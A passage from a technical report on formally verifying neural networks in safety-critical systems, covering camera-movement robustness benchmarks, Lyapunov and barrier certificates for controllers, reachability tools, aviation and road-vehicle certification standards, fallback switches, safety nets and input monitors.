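| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertically, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll, which simply rotates the flat image, was much easier to certify than pitch or yaw. The distances in metres depend on an assumed viewpoint because the images show handwritten digits, which have no real position in a street.

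The zeros do not prove that the traffic sign networks fail on every image, because 178 of the 600 checks on them ran out of time. The linear bounds also include some images that no camera movement would produce, so a network can fail a check without making a real mistake.

Describing the images can take longer than verifying the network. For CIFAR-10, calculating the pixel bounds took 31 minutes on average and verification took 41 seconds. For traffic signs, calculating the bounds took about 5 minutes and verification took about 89 minutes.

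For the network that reports whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16 per cent of test images for camera shifts of up to 10 cm, and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1°. Its developers had not trained it for robustness.

### How far a robot's camera moves

The MetaRoom benchmark simulates an indoor robot's camera using a dense cloud of measured 3D points. Its networks have four or six layers and sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 categories. The camera either moves along or turns about one axis. For each movement, the specification gives the lowest and highest value of every pixel.

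This format works with any verifier, but it loses the relations between pixels. A single number controls the camera, yet the specification allows 5,376 values to vary independently. The permitted movements are therefore tiny, such as 0.01 mm and 0.00025°.

A robot that travels at 1 metre per second and takes 30 frames a second moves about 33 mm between frames, which is about 3,300 times the 0.01 mm shift that each proof covers in either direction. Each proof therefore covers 0.02 mm in total, so covering a metre in a straight line would take 50,000 proofs. Covering a square metre of floor would take 2.5 billion, even if the robot never turned.

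Statistical guarantees and ordinary tests allow larger camera movements. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) uses conformal inference to bound the actions of a network that controls a robot from camera images. It draws camera positions and angles at random from a small range, so its guarantee does not cover the worst position in that range. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) moves the camera much farther in its tests of robots that handle objects, but it does not prove any guarantee.

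| Case | Camera shift | Camera turn |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom, proofs | 0.01 mm | 0.00025° |
| Robot control, statistical guarantee | 1 mm | 1° |
| Runway network, proofs for a minority of images | 10 cm | 1° |
| Robot handling, hardest test | 12 cm | 12° |
| Between frames, at 1 metre and 90° per second | 33 mm | 3° |

The same shift matters less when the object is farther away, so the distances are not strictly comparable. But this effect is too small to explain the gap between MetaRoom and a moving robot.

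### Learned and reconstructed scenes

Some changes, such as snowfall, have no simple formula, but a generative model can be trained to produce them. Another competition benchmark joins such a model to a digit classifier. The generative model takes an original image and a short list of numbers and returns an altered image. The precondition covers every image it can produce when those numbers stay close to their average.

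The benchmark's model learned to slant digits sideways, which a formula could have described exactly. Slanting is therefore a convenient test, but the approach is most useful for changes that nobody can write a formula for, and it is hard to show that a model of those changes produces every realistic case.

In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) used three-dimensional scenes that software reconstructs from images. They bounded every step of the calculation that turns a scene and a camera position into a picture, then passed the resulting pixel bounds to a verifier. To keep the bounds tight, they divided each camera path into small pieces. For one aeroplane, they divided a full circle at a distance of 40 metres into 62,832 pieces, each about 4 mm long.

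The table compares the share of pieces proved error-free with the share in which sampled images revealed no error. The true error-free share lies between the two.

| Network and object | Camera path | No error in samples | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, aeroplane | Full circle | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Classifier, car | Full circle | 96.3% | 76.7% |
| Classifier, lorry | Full circle | 71.8% | 31.9% |
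| Detector, aeroplane | 6 m | 81.5% | 51.4% |
| Detector, lorry | 1 m | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Position estimator, aeroplane | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% |

These are much closer to statements an engineer would want, such as "the network recognises this aeroplane from the side". But each proof covers only one object in one scene, with the camera at a fixed height and distance. The proof for the aeroplane took 19 hours, so repeating it for 100 heights would take about 80 days. The proofs also hold for the real aeroplane only if the reconstruction is accurate.

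### Boxes and labelled pixels

Output requirements are also harder to state for detectors than for classifiers. A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, or draw its box in the wrong place. The competition's property for a reduced YOLO detector covers only missed objects.

The usual measure of how accurately a predicted box is placed is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box is 100 pixels wide and the prediction is 10 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82. For a distant pedestrian 15 pixels wide, the same error gives an IoU of 5/25, or 0.2.

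*COMMIT* (2024) certifies lower bounds on detection confidence and IoU for systems that combine several sensors, when a vehicle rotates or changes its distance along the road. The method divides the range of angles or distances into intervals, bounds how much the sensor data can change within each one, and applies a form of randomised smoothing.

A high IoU is only a proxy for safety. A box half the size of the correct one and a box twice its size can both have an IoU of 0.5, but a car that underestimates the size of an obstacle is more likely to hit it. An engineer could instead require the predicted box to contain the whole object, but a detector could meet that requirement by drawing a box around the entire image.

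For segmentation, researchers usually report the share of pixels they can certify. Hashemi and colleagues gave 0.08 per cent as an upper limit for uncertified pixels. Even that limit allows about 1,700 uncertified pixels in a street scene of 2,048 by 1,024, enough to cover a pedestrian 28 pixels wide and 60 tall. A useful specification would have to account for where the uncertified pixels are and what they show.

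### Conditions missing from the data

The proof that the small network's output stays below 2.5 assumes that both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, the output is 4, which does not contradict the proof because x₁ is out of range. An engineer can easily check whether two numbers are in range, but it is much harder to check whether a snowy street belongs to the conditions the training photographs represent. Nobody has defined those conditions in terms of pixels, and listing "snow" in an operational design domain does not do so.

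Traffic signs provide a way to measure the open-world problem that Rahman and colleagues described. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports the accuracy of two networks trained on German signs and tested on signs from three countries.

| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
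| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |

For the network with larger images, the error rate on Chinese signs was five times the rate on German signs. The test also excluded 43 of the 58 kinds of sign in the Chinese collection because they had no counterpart in the German data. The networks have no label for those signs, so they would have misclassified every one. A verifier could still prove that a network's answer to such a sign was locally robust.

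Changing the viewpoint can have a larger effect. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, sampling found no classification errors in 96.0 per cent of the pieces when the camera circled the aeroplane from 10 metres above it. At the same distance but 36 metres above, the figure was 25.6 per cent. The higher views came from a different type of reconstruction, which may account for part of the drop.

### Whether specification is a bigger obstacle than size

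With an instant verifier, engineers could determine exactly for which test images the network's answer is robust, and a robot could check every camera frame as it arrived. But the engineers would still not know whether the network finds all the pedestrians.

However, engineers have never needed a complete specification for a proof to be useful. Astrée's proof about the Airbus A340's software ruled out a dangerous class of faults, although it did not show that the software would fly the aircraft correctly. Partial specifications can do the same for perception. An engineer can require that a network keep detecting a runway in view when the camera turns by one degree, without defining what a runway looks like. A network that breaks this rule has a real fault, and the results for the runway network suggest that it has many such faults.

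Some perception tasks also have exact answers. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies estimates of a camera's position and orientation from its view of a known target. The right answer is six numbers, so the property is easy to state. It is also easy to state for an aircraft's position relative to a surveyed runway. In such cases, the main limits are the size of the network and the looseness of the bounds. Ji and colleagues could state what they wanted to prove, but in the table's six cases, between 5 and 40 per cent of the pieces had neither a proof nor a known error.

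For recognising pedestrians, the lack of a complete specification is a larger obstacle than the limits of verifiers. Engineers can add partial requirements one at a time, such as tolerance of glare or of a slightly tilted camera, and better verifiers would let them prove that larger networks meet more of these requirements. But nobody knows how to tell when the list is complete.

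## Proving that a robot controlled by a network settles and stays safe

Stating where a robot should go is much easier than defining what a pedestrian looks like. For example, a drone should return to its hovering position after a disturbance and never hit the ground. Control engineers have proved such claims about simpler controllers for decades, and researchers have adapted their methods to neural networks. These proofs describe the motion of the whole machine, so they depend on a model of its physics as well as on the network.

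### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Suppose a robot is at position x on a line and its target is at 0. Ten times a second, a network reads x and chooses a velocity u, which moves the robot to x + 0.1u by the next reading. A network with two ReLUs can compute u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, so the next position is 0.9x.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the robot settles at the target. It must meet three conditions:

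1. V is zero at the target.
2. V is positive everywhere else.
3. V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, so V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state).

V(x) = x² works for this robot because V falls by 19 per cent at each step, from x² to 0.81x². Checking one step from every position in a region covers all later steps too, as long as no step takes the robot outside that region.

A barrier function proves that the robot stays safe. If there is a wall at x = 2 and the robot starts at 1.5 or less, b(x) = 1.5 − x is a barrier function. It is negative at the wall and zero or more at every permitted start. A robot at 1.5 or less moves to 1.35 or less, so b never becomes negative and the robot never reaches the wall.

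A robot can meet the barrier condition and still wander back and forth forever. In two dimensions, a robot can also head straight through an obstacle to its target while V keeps falling. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe functions that guarantee both settling and safety. They consider the approach attractive for tasks such as regulating temperature, but note that constructing valid functions for large networks is still a research problem.

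### Learning the function and checking it

Nobody can easily guess a good Lyapunov function for a drone, so researchers train one together with the controller. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, constructed V so that the first two conditions always hold:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(target)| + a term that grows with the distance from the target

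Here φ is a neural network. Training repeatedly searches for states where V does not fall fast enough and adjusts both networks so that it does. The search can miss some of these states, so a verifier must check the third condition afterwards. Yang and colleagues combined the controller, the equations of motion and V into one calculation and gave it to the verifier α,β-CROWN, which split the range of states into smaller and smaller boxes.

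Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box of states, then certified only the largest set of the form V < ρ that fit inside the box. In the new method, the verifier has to prove that V falls only at states in the box where V is below ρ, and that the next state stays in the box.

The example extends the robot above to two dimensions, in a square where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Every step shrinks both coordinates by a tenth, so the robot settles from anywhere in the square. The older method certifies only the circle of radius 1, which covers 79 per cent of the square, while the new one certifies the whole square. The change was essential for a simulated drone, because the search found counterexamples throughout training under the old requirement.

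### Why a whole region is harder than one image

A stability proof, unlike a proof of local robustness, has to cover a wide range of positions, angles and speeds. Many neurons change state over that range and the bounds are loose, so the verifier has to divide the range into smaller parts. The time this takes grows quickly with the number of variables.

States near the target are also hard to verify. When the robot on the line is at x = 0.01, V falls by only 0.000019 in a step, so a bound that is off by 0.0001 can't prove that V falls. Yang and colleagues changed how α,β-CROWN chooses its splits so that they concentrate on states near the target.

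A stability proof must also hold at every state in the region. A certified accuracy of 66 per cent is a respectable result for an image classifier, but a single state at which V rises invalidates the proof. The engineer must then retrain the network or accept a smaller region.

The table shows how long Yang and colleagues took to verify their trained systems. When the controller does not receive the full state, a second network estimates the rest, and the proof must include the estimation errors as extra variables.

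| Simulated system | What the controller receives | Variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these systems have only a moderate number of variables. Earlier methods with formal guarantees had handled up to about four. One earlier team had reported a proof for a six-variable aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found that the team's program had skipped some states. The corrected program could not complete the proof.

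Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reduced verification times by training on provable bounds instead of individual counterexamples. Their program divides the states into boxes and bounds the worst possible violation in each. It splits the boxes it cannot yet verify and adjusts the networks to tighten the bounds. The final verification can start from these boxes.

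Verifying the drone with full state information then took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, for a region 16 times as large. With lidar, it took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, for a region 164 times as large. If the 164 refers to volume, the region is a little less than twice as wide in each of its eight dimensions.

### Tiny networks in the verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a stability benchmark based on this work. The benchmark uses a single network with 275 parameters and six inputs, which combines a controller, a Lyapunov function V and the motion of a drone in a vertical plane. Each of the 80 problems covers the states where V lies between two given values, and the time limit averages about 27 seconds per problem.

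α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The next best tool settled nine and proved none. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of the far larger VGG16, but none of these.

A second benchmark, cersyve, tests barrier-like safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A verifier must show that, throughout a bounded range of states, the certificate excludes unsafe states and the system never leaves the set the certificate marks as safe. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. The split is probably even because the benchmark includes two versions of each certificate, from before and after its final training.

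### What a stability proof assumes

The proofs by Yang and by Shi and their colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known exactly, but a real drone has worn propellers and flies in wind. The competition benchmark is even further from reality because it replaces the equations with a small network trained to imitate them, so its proofs apply to that network, not to the original equations. Yang and colleagues also assume that only the starting state is uncertain, which leaves out sensor noise during flight.

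Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, warns that a system with a digital controller may never converge, because the controller's output can round to zero near the target. If the robot on the line rounded its speed to the nearest 0.1, it would stop once it came within 0.05 of the target, even though V(x) = x² proves that the version without rounding keeps approaching. Manino is working on certificates that exclude a small zone around the target and account for rounding everywhere else.

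### Following every possible motion

If no Lyapunov or barrier function is available, a verifier can use reachability analysis, which calculates the set of all states the robot could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. This analysis usually covers only a limited time, so proving that a drone stays level for five seconds does not prove that it stays level after that.

Errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Suppose the robot on the line starts between −1 and 1. Interval bounds put its speed between −1 and 1 and its next position between −1.1 and 1.1, because they do not account for the robot always moving towards the target. After 50 steps, the bounds allow positions up to 117, while the robot is actually within about 0.005 of the target.

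Better tools describe the states with polynomials or other shapes that keep the link between position and speed. They would be exact for this robot, but with curved motion and larger networks they still add a little error at every step.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control problems. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results.

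| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance as the car ahead brakes | 6 | 100 | 5 s | Four tools, 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Vehicle drives to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Three tools, 7 to 11 seconds |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Four tools, 2 to 33 seconds |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Two tools, 2 and 7 minutes |
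| Drone climbs to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | Two tools, 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | Not given | 10 s | One tool, for a smaller set of starts |
| Spacecraft docks with another | 4 | 512 | 40 s | None for the full set of starts |

The two obstacle-avoiding controllers have the same design, but the tool CORA took 2.3 seconds on the robustly trained one and 412 seconds on the other. Another tool, JuliaReach, could not verify the drone from the full range of starting positions and speeds. It succeeded when each of the six uncertain variables was limited to a hundredth of its original range, which leaves one trillionth of the starting states.

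The pole problem is difficult partly because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the bounds looser. CORA's proof narrows each starting variable to 40 per cent of its original range, so it covers 2.6 per cent of the original starting states.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the docking problem to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends on distance. But CORA's set of possible positions also "explodes over time" while its simulations remain stable, so accumulated error probably contributes. The organisers reused the problems from 2025, and the tools proved and refuted essentially the same ones as before, though JuliaReach became much faster.

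One problem puts a collision-avoidance system like ACAS Xu in a simulated encounter, which the original proofs about ACAS Xu's networks did not do. The aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below and must stay more than 100 feet above it. When the descent starts at 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the system's advice is safe if the pilot responds with a mid-range acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot responds in the worst permitted way.

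Violations occurred in both cases at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. No network could have prevented them, because from the closest starting position even the strongest climb in the model would leave a gap of at most 99.5 feet after two seconds.

The result can also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a controller updating every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation.

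### A camera in the loop

Yang and colleagues could include lidar because a short formula uses the drone's height and tilt to calculate each distance the lidar measures. No such formula exists for camera images, which they leave to future work. Fink and colleagues write that most general-purpose tools for analysing feedback loops do not scale to networks with many parameters.

One solution is to join the controller to an image generator, as in the taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026. The benchmark's joined network comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), in which Sydney Katz and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. The joined network has only four inputs, two of which give the aircraft's position and heading.

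A verifier can divide the aircraft's possible positions and headings into small cells and bound the steering command in each. It then uses the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. By repeating these steps, Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

The generator might never produce a skid mark or a patch of glare, so Katz and colleagues also measured how well it reproduces the range of plausible images. They tested this only on samples, which does not prove that the generator covers the whole range.

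In the competition's benchmark, tools check whether simple linear formulas predict the joined network's steering command to within a stated margin. Nine tools settled every problem, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. An engineer could then analyse the aircraft's motion using the formulas and their margins instead of the network.

### Assuming a limit on the camera's errors

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof and treat the camera and its network as an imperfect position sensor, as *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020), by Dean, Matni and colleagues, does. Such an assumption about the sensor's output is often called a perception contract.

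Suppose the robot on the line has a camera that estimates its position with an error e of at most 0.1. The robot's next position is 0.9x − 0.1e, so it gets closer to the target whenever it is more than 0.1 away. It ends up within about 0.1 of the target, though it may never reach it exactly. It also stays clear of the wall, because from 1.5 it can move to 1.36 at most.

This argument works for a perception network of any size because it doesn't require analyzing the network. But the limit of 0.1 is an assumption. Proving it would require verifying the network on every image the camera could take from every position, which brings back the problems of scale and specification. Dean and colleagues estimate the limit from samples and assume that both the images and the network's estimates change smoothly as the robot moves.

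A probabilistic contract allows occasional errors. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced a taxiing aircraft's camera and network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake on test images, which let them calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* estimates error limits that vary with the system's state, so a few difficult positions don't loosen the limits everywhere.

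Small failure rates add up over a journey. If estimates from the robot's camera stay within their error limit for 99.9 per cent of images, and the camera takes ten images a second, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a minute is 45 per cent, assuming independent errors. A single bad estimate may do little harm, but glare can spoil many images in a row, and a contract based on separate test images does not limit how long such a run lasts.

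## How systems that contain networks are certified

Before a neural network can fly, aviation regulators ask its developers for evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished network's performance. They do not yet require a mathematical proof about the network, and they currently limit networks to functions whose failure would do limited harm. Engineers can also design the rest of the system to stay safe when the network is wrong.

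### What aviation regulators ask for

The main European guidance is an EASA concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Companies can use it to prepare for approval until binding rules exist. It covers systems that assist a person and systems that act automatically while a person watches and can override them. At first, EASA will accept only systems whose learned parts are below levels A and B, the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

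The concept paper replaces part of the usual development process with "learning assurance". Developers cannot trace each requirement to a line of code, so they must show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. They must also show that the network performs well enough on inputs that were not used in training.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Going down the left side, they refine requirements into code, and going up the right side, they test larger and larger parts of the system against those requirements. EASA adds a second V for the network, which makes a W:

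1. Engineers write requirements for the network and define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.
2. They collect, label and prepare data, and divide them into separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. They train the network and check its accuracy, its performance on new inputs and its response to small changes in the input.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that it has kept those properties.
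5. They install it and test the whole system against the original requirements.

The operational design domain is a list of parameters, such as the brightness of an image or the blur from a vibrating camera, with a permitted range for each. The range for one parameter can depend on the value of another. Developers use the list to decide which data to collect, and experts review whether the list is complete.

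Covering every combination of parameter ranges is difficult. Ten parameters with five ranges each give about 9.8 million combinations, so a million images could cover at most about a tenth of them. Developers therefore have to argue that the network will also work in combinations missing from the data.

EASA also expects the system to detect inputs from outside the domain and respond safely, though it acknowledges in the concept paper that this can be much harder for images than for a few sensor readings.

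In November 2025 EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each area of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work, but not the second.

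In June 2026 EASA also published a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft extends the guidance to systems that work with little or no human supervision, and to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

### The unfinished industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which could play the role that DO-178C plays for ordinary software. It was still a draft in early December 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, gives a target date of 31 December 2026, half a year later than the previous target. Supporting reports, including one on applying the standard to particular systems, are due in June 2027.

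According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in use. It will not apply above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

They also report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process. The FAA wants more evidence about the trained network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes. A verifier can sometimes prove a limit on the change in output, so the FAA's approach could give proofs a larger role, though it does not require them.

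### Where proofs enter

According to Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), certification guidance encourages developers to use formal methods when they manage the learning process and when they verify the version of the network that will run on the aircraft. The methods are optional. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools or methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

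In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) distinguishes three properties that developers need to show. Generalisation concerns inputs between the training examples. Stability, which verification researchers call local robustness, concerns small changes to an example. Robustness, in Cofer's usage, concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. Existing verifiers are best suited to stability, because an example and a radius are enough to specify it.

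EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an industrial network in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Its input is a series of sensor readings over time, and maintenance staff use its output on the ground.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) turns requirements for this network into mathematical properties. These include stability, which means that a small change in the readings must not greatly change the estimate, and monotonicity, which concerns how the estimate responds when an indicator of wear follows a steeper trend. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes three networks for the same task and a third type of property, which requires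 the estimate to stay in an expected range when the readings are in given ranges.

Engineers would like these properties to hold for every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only around each point in the test data, which made the problem small enough for existing tools. They used bound propagation to look for proofs and simulation to look for counterexamples. The approach worked on a network of this kind, but the results do not cover inputs far from the test points. They left it to later work to calculate how much the local checks could miss.

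EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help meet several of the agency's objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. It calls for more research on networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. A ground-based bearing estimator is also far less critical than a network that guides a landing.

Proofs can establish more when the correct answer is known for every input. A Collins Aerospace talk published by MathWorks describes how to prove a limit on a network's error instead of estimating one from samples. The method divides the inputs into regions and tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one, subdividing regions where necessary. It is intended for networks that imitate a known function with a few bounded inputs.

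Cofer argued that such methods could justify using small networks even at level A, if their inputs are a few well-defined numbers. This goes further than EASA or the draft standard now allows. Cofer considered vision networks the hardest to verify, because they are large and their requirements are difficult to write.

### Standards for road vehicles and other machines

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics. But a car whose camera and computer work as designed can still hit a pedestrian if its network fails to recognise the person in low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind.

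Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design to address known hazards, and use simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones. A proof could show that a network handles a known scenario, such as a small camera movement, but it cannot reveal an unknown one.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers selecting data, developing the AI system and monitoring it after release. Developers must assemble the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough. The argument can include proofs about networks, but the standard does not require them.

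ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers AI in safety functions more generally, including those in industrial machines. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional measures, and no known measures are sufficient for the third. Its guidance also depends on how a system uses AI, since a network that only suggests an action poses less risk than one that takes it. TR 5469 contains only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to add requirements.

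One standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), deals specifically with using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It defines four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance (how much each input affects the output) and reachability (which states a system controlled by the network can reach). It gives developers a common vocabulary for stating what they have proved, but it does not make large networks easier to verify.

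### A simple fallback and a switch

Engineers can avoid verifying a complicated network by letting a simpler program override it. The system then needs a fallback that they can verify and a switch that selects it in time.

The robot in the earlier example moves along a line from x to x + 0.1u at each step and must not reach the wall at 2. The switch accepts the network's value of u only if the next position would be at most 1.5. Otherwise it uses the fallback u = −x, which moves the robot towards 0. A robot that starts at 1.5 or less never passes 1.5, whatever the network outputs.

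The proof covers one comparison, one formula and the robot's motion, so it holds for a network of any size. It does not show that the robot will reach its target, because the network could keep the robot still. It also assumes that the switch receives the robot's correct position. If the position came from a camera network whose estimate was 0.6 too low, the switch could let the robot move to 2.1, which is past the wall.

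Cofer describes an aircraft demonstration of this design. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a plan to avoid another aircraft. A separate program predicts where each plan would lead, and a selector chooses between them. The tests included a moving area of bad weather and a deliberately defective network.

The other aircraft reported its position by radio, so the program did not have to find it in a camera image. A fallback for a perception network is harder to build, because another system must detect any pedestrian the network misses. A car could use radar to brake for any large object ahead, but radar has its own errors and cannot read a traffic light.

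Verification is still useful in a system with a fallback. According to Cofer, the verifier Marabou confirmed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. It also found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Developers can correct such mistakes before flight, so the system relies on its fallback less often.

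### A safety net for a known table

A safety net corrects a network's mistakes in advance. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built one for simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The correct advice comes from a table that is too large for current aircraft computers, some of which have only 512 megabytes of memory.

They trained a network to imitate the table, ran it on every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong in a much smaller table. In use, the system checks the small table first and runs the network only if the entry isn't there. If the full table had a million entries and the network got 97 per cent right, the small table would need 30,000 entries.

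The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and reproduced at least 97 per cent of the data. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It gave the same advice as the table at every point on the grid.

An aircraft's actual position usually lies between grid points, where nobody has checked the network. The guarantee therefore applies only if the system first rounds its inputs to the grid. An earlier safety net, which Christensen and colleagues describe, avoided this limitation by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes. A bound-propagation tool tried to prove that the network's advice was right throughout each box, and slower exact solvers then worked on the boxes it could not settle. Any box that still had no proof went into the table.

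In this design, an inconclusive proof increases memory use but does not make the system unsafe. However, the earlier work covered only fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Neither version would work for camera images, because even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values, and nobody has a table with the right answer for each. Safety nets are useful when a network compresses answers that engineers already know.

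### Monitors that watch for unfamiliar inputs

For perception, engineers can add a monitor that checks each image or the network's response to it. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed a method in 2018 that stores patterns of active neurons:

1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again. For each image that it labels correctly, they record which neurons in one of its last layers are on.
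2. They store a separate set of patterns for each label.
3. In use, the monitor compares each new pattern with the set for the label that the network has chosen. It raises an alarm if it finds no match.

Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because a layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns and a million training images can produce at most a million of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. With a tolerance of two neurons, each stored pattern matches up to 821 patterns, including itself. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but also lets more mistakes through.

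Such a monitor can miss inputs outside the permitted range, as the small network with two hidden neurons shows. Suppose x₁ was larger than the absolute value of x₂ in every training example, so both neurons were on each time. The input x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 1 switches the second neuron off, and the monitor raises an alarm. The input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 is outside the permitted range, but it turns both neurons on, so the monitor accepts it.

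Engineers can measure the monitor's false alarm rate on separate test images, and the held-out test bound then gives an upper limit on that rate for new images from the same source. They can limit the share of mistakes the monitor misses in the same way, but only for mistakes like those they have collected. The monitor is most needed in conditions nobody anticipated, and no test set contains a representative sample of those. An attacker might also find an altered image that fools the network while producing a familiar pattern.

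Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance. If a camera takes 30 images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, the monitor raises a false alarm about every three seconds. Engineers could require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 5 metres in the time the camera takes five images.

A system with a monitor therefore still needs design-time evidence. Before it enters service, someone has to show that the monitor catches enough mistakes and that the car can respond safely to an alarm.

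### Dividing a failure target

Suppose a system may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the limit for a major failure in aviation. Its network makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours on average. The monitor misses 1 per cent of these mistakes, and the fallback always works when the monitor raises an alarm. The rate of dangerous failures is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which just meets the target. Neither the network nor the monitor has to be extremely reliable.

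The calculation fails if engineers measured the 1 per cent in ordinary conditions and some conditions defeat both parts. Suppose 5 per cent of the network's mistakes happen in glare that also blinds the monitor, and the monitor still misses 1 per cent of the rest. The share it misses is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

and the system fails about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, six times the limit. A monitor that was perfect in all other conditions would reduce this only to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

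Using two networks instead of a network and a monitor leads to the same problem. EASA's concept paper warns developers who duplicate a function to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. Networks trained on the same images may well fail on the same unusual pedestrian. A monitor that reads the network's neurons depends on the same camera as the network, so a different kind of sensor is more likely to provide independent protection.

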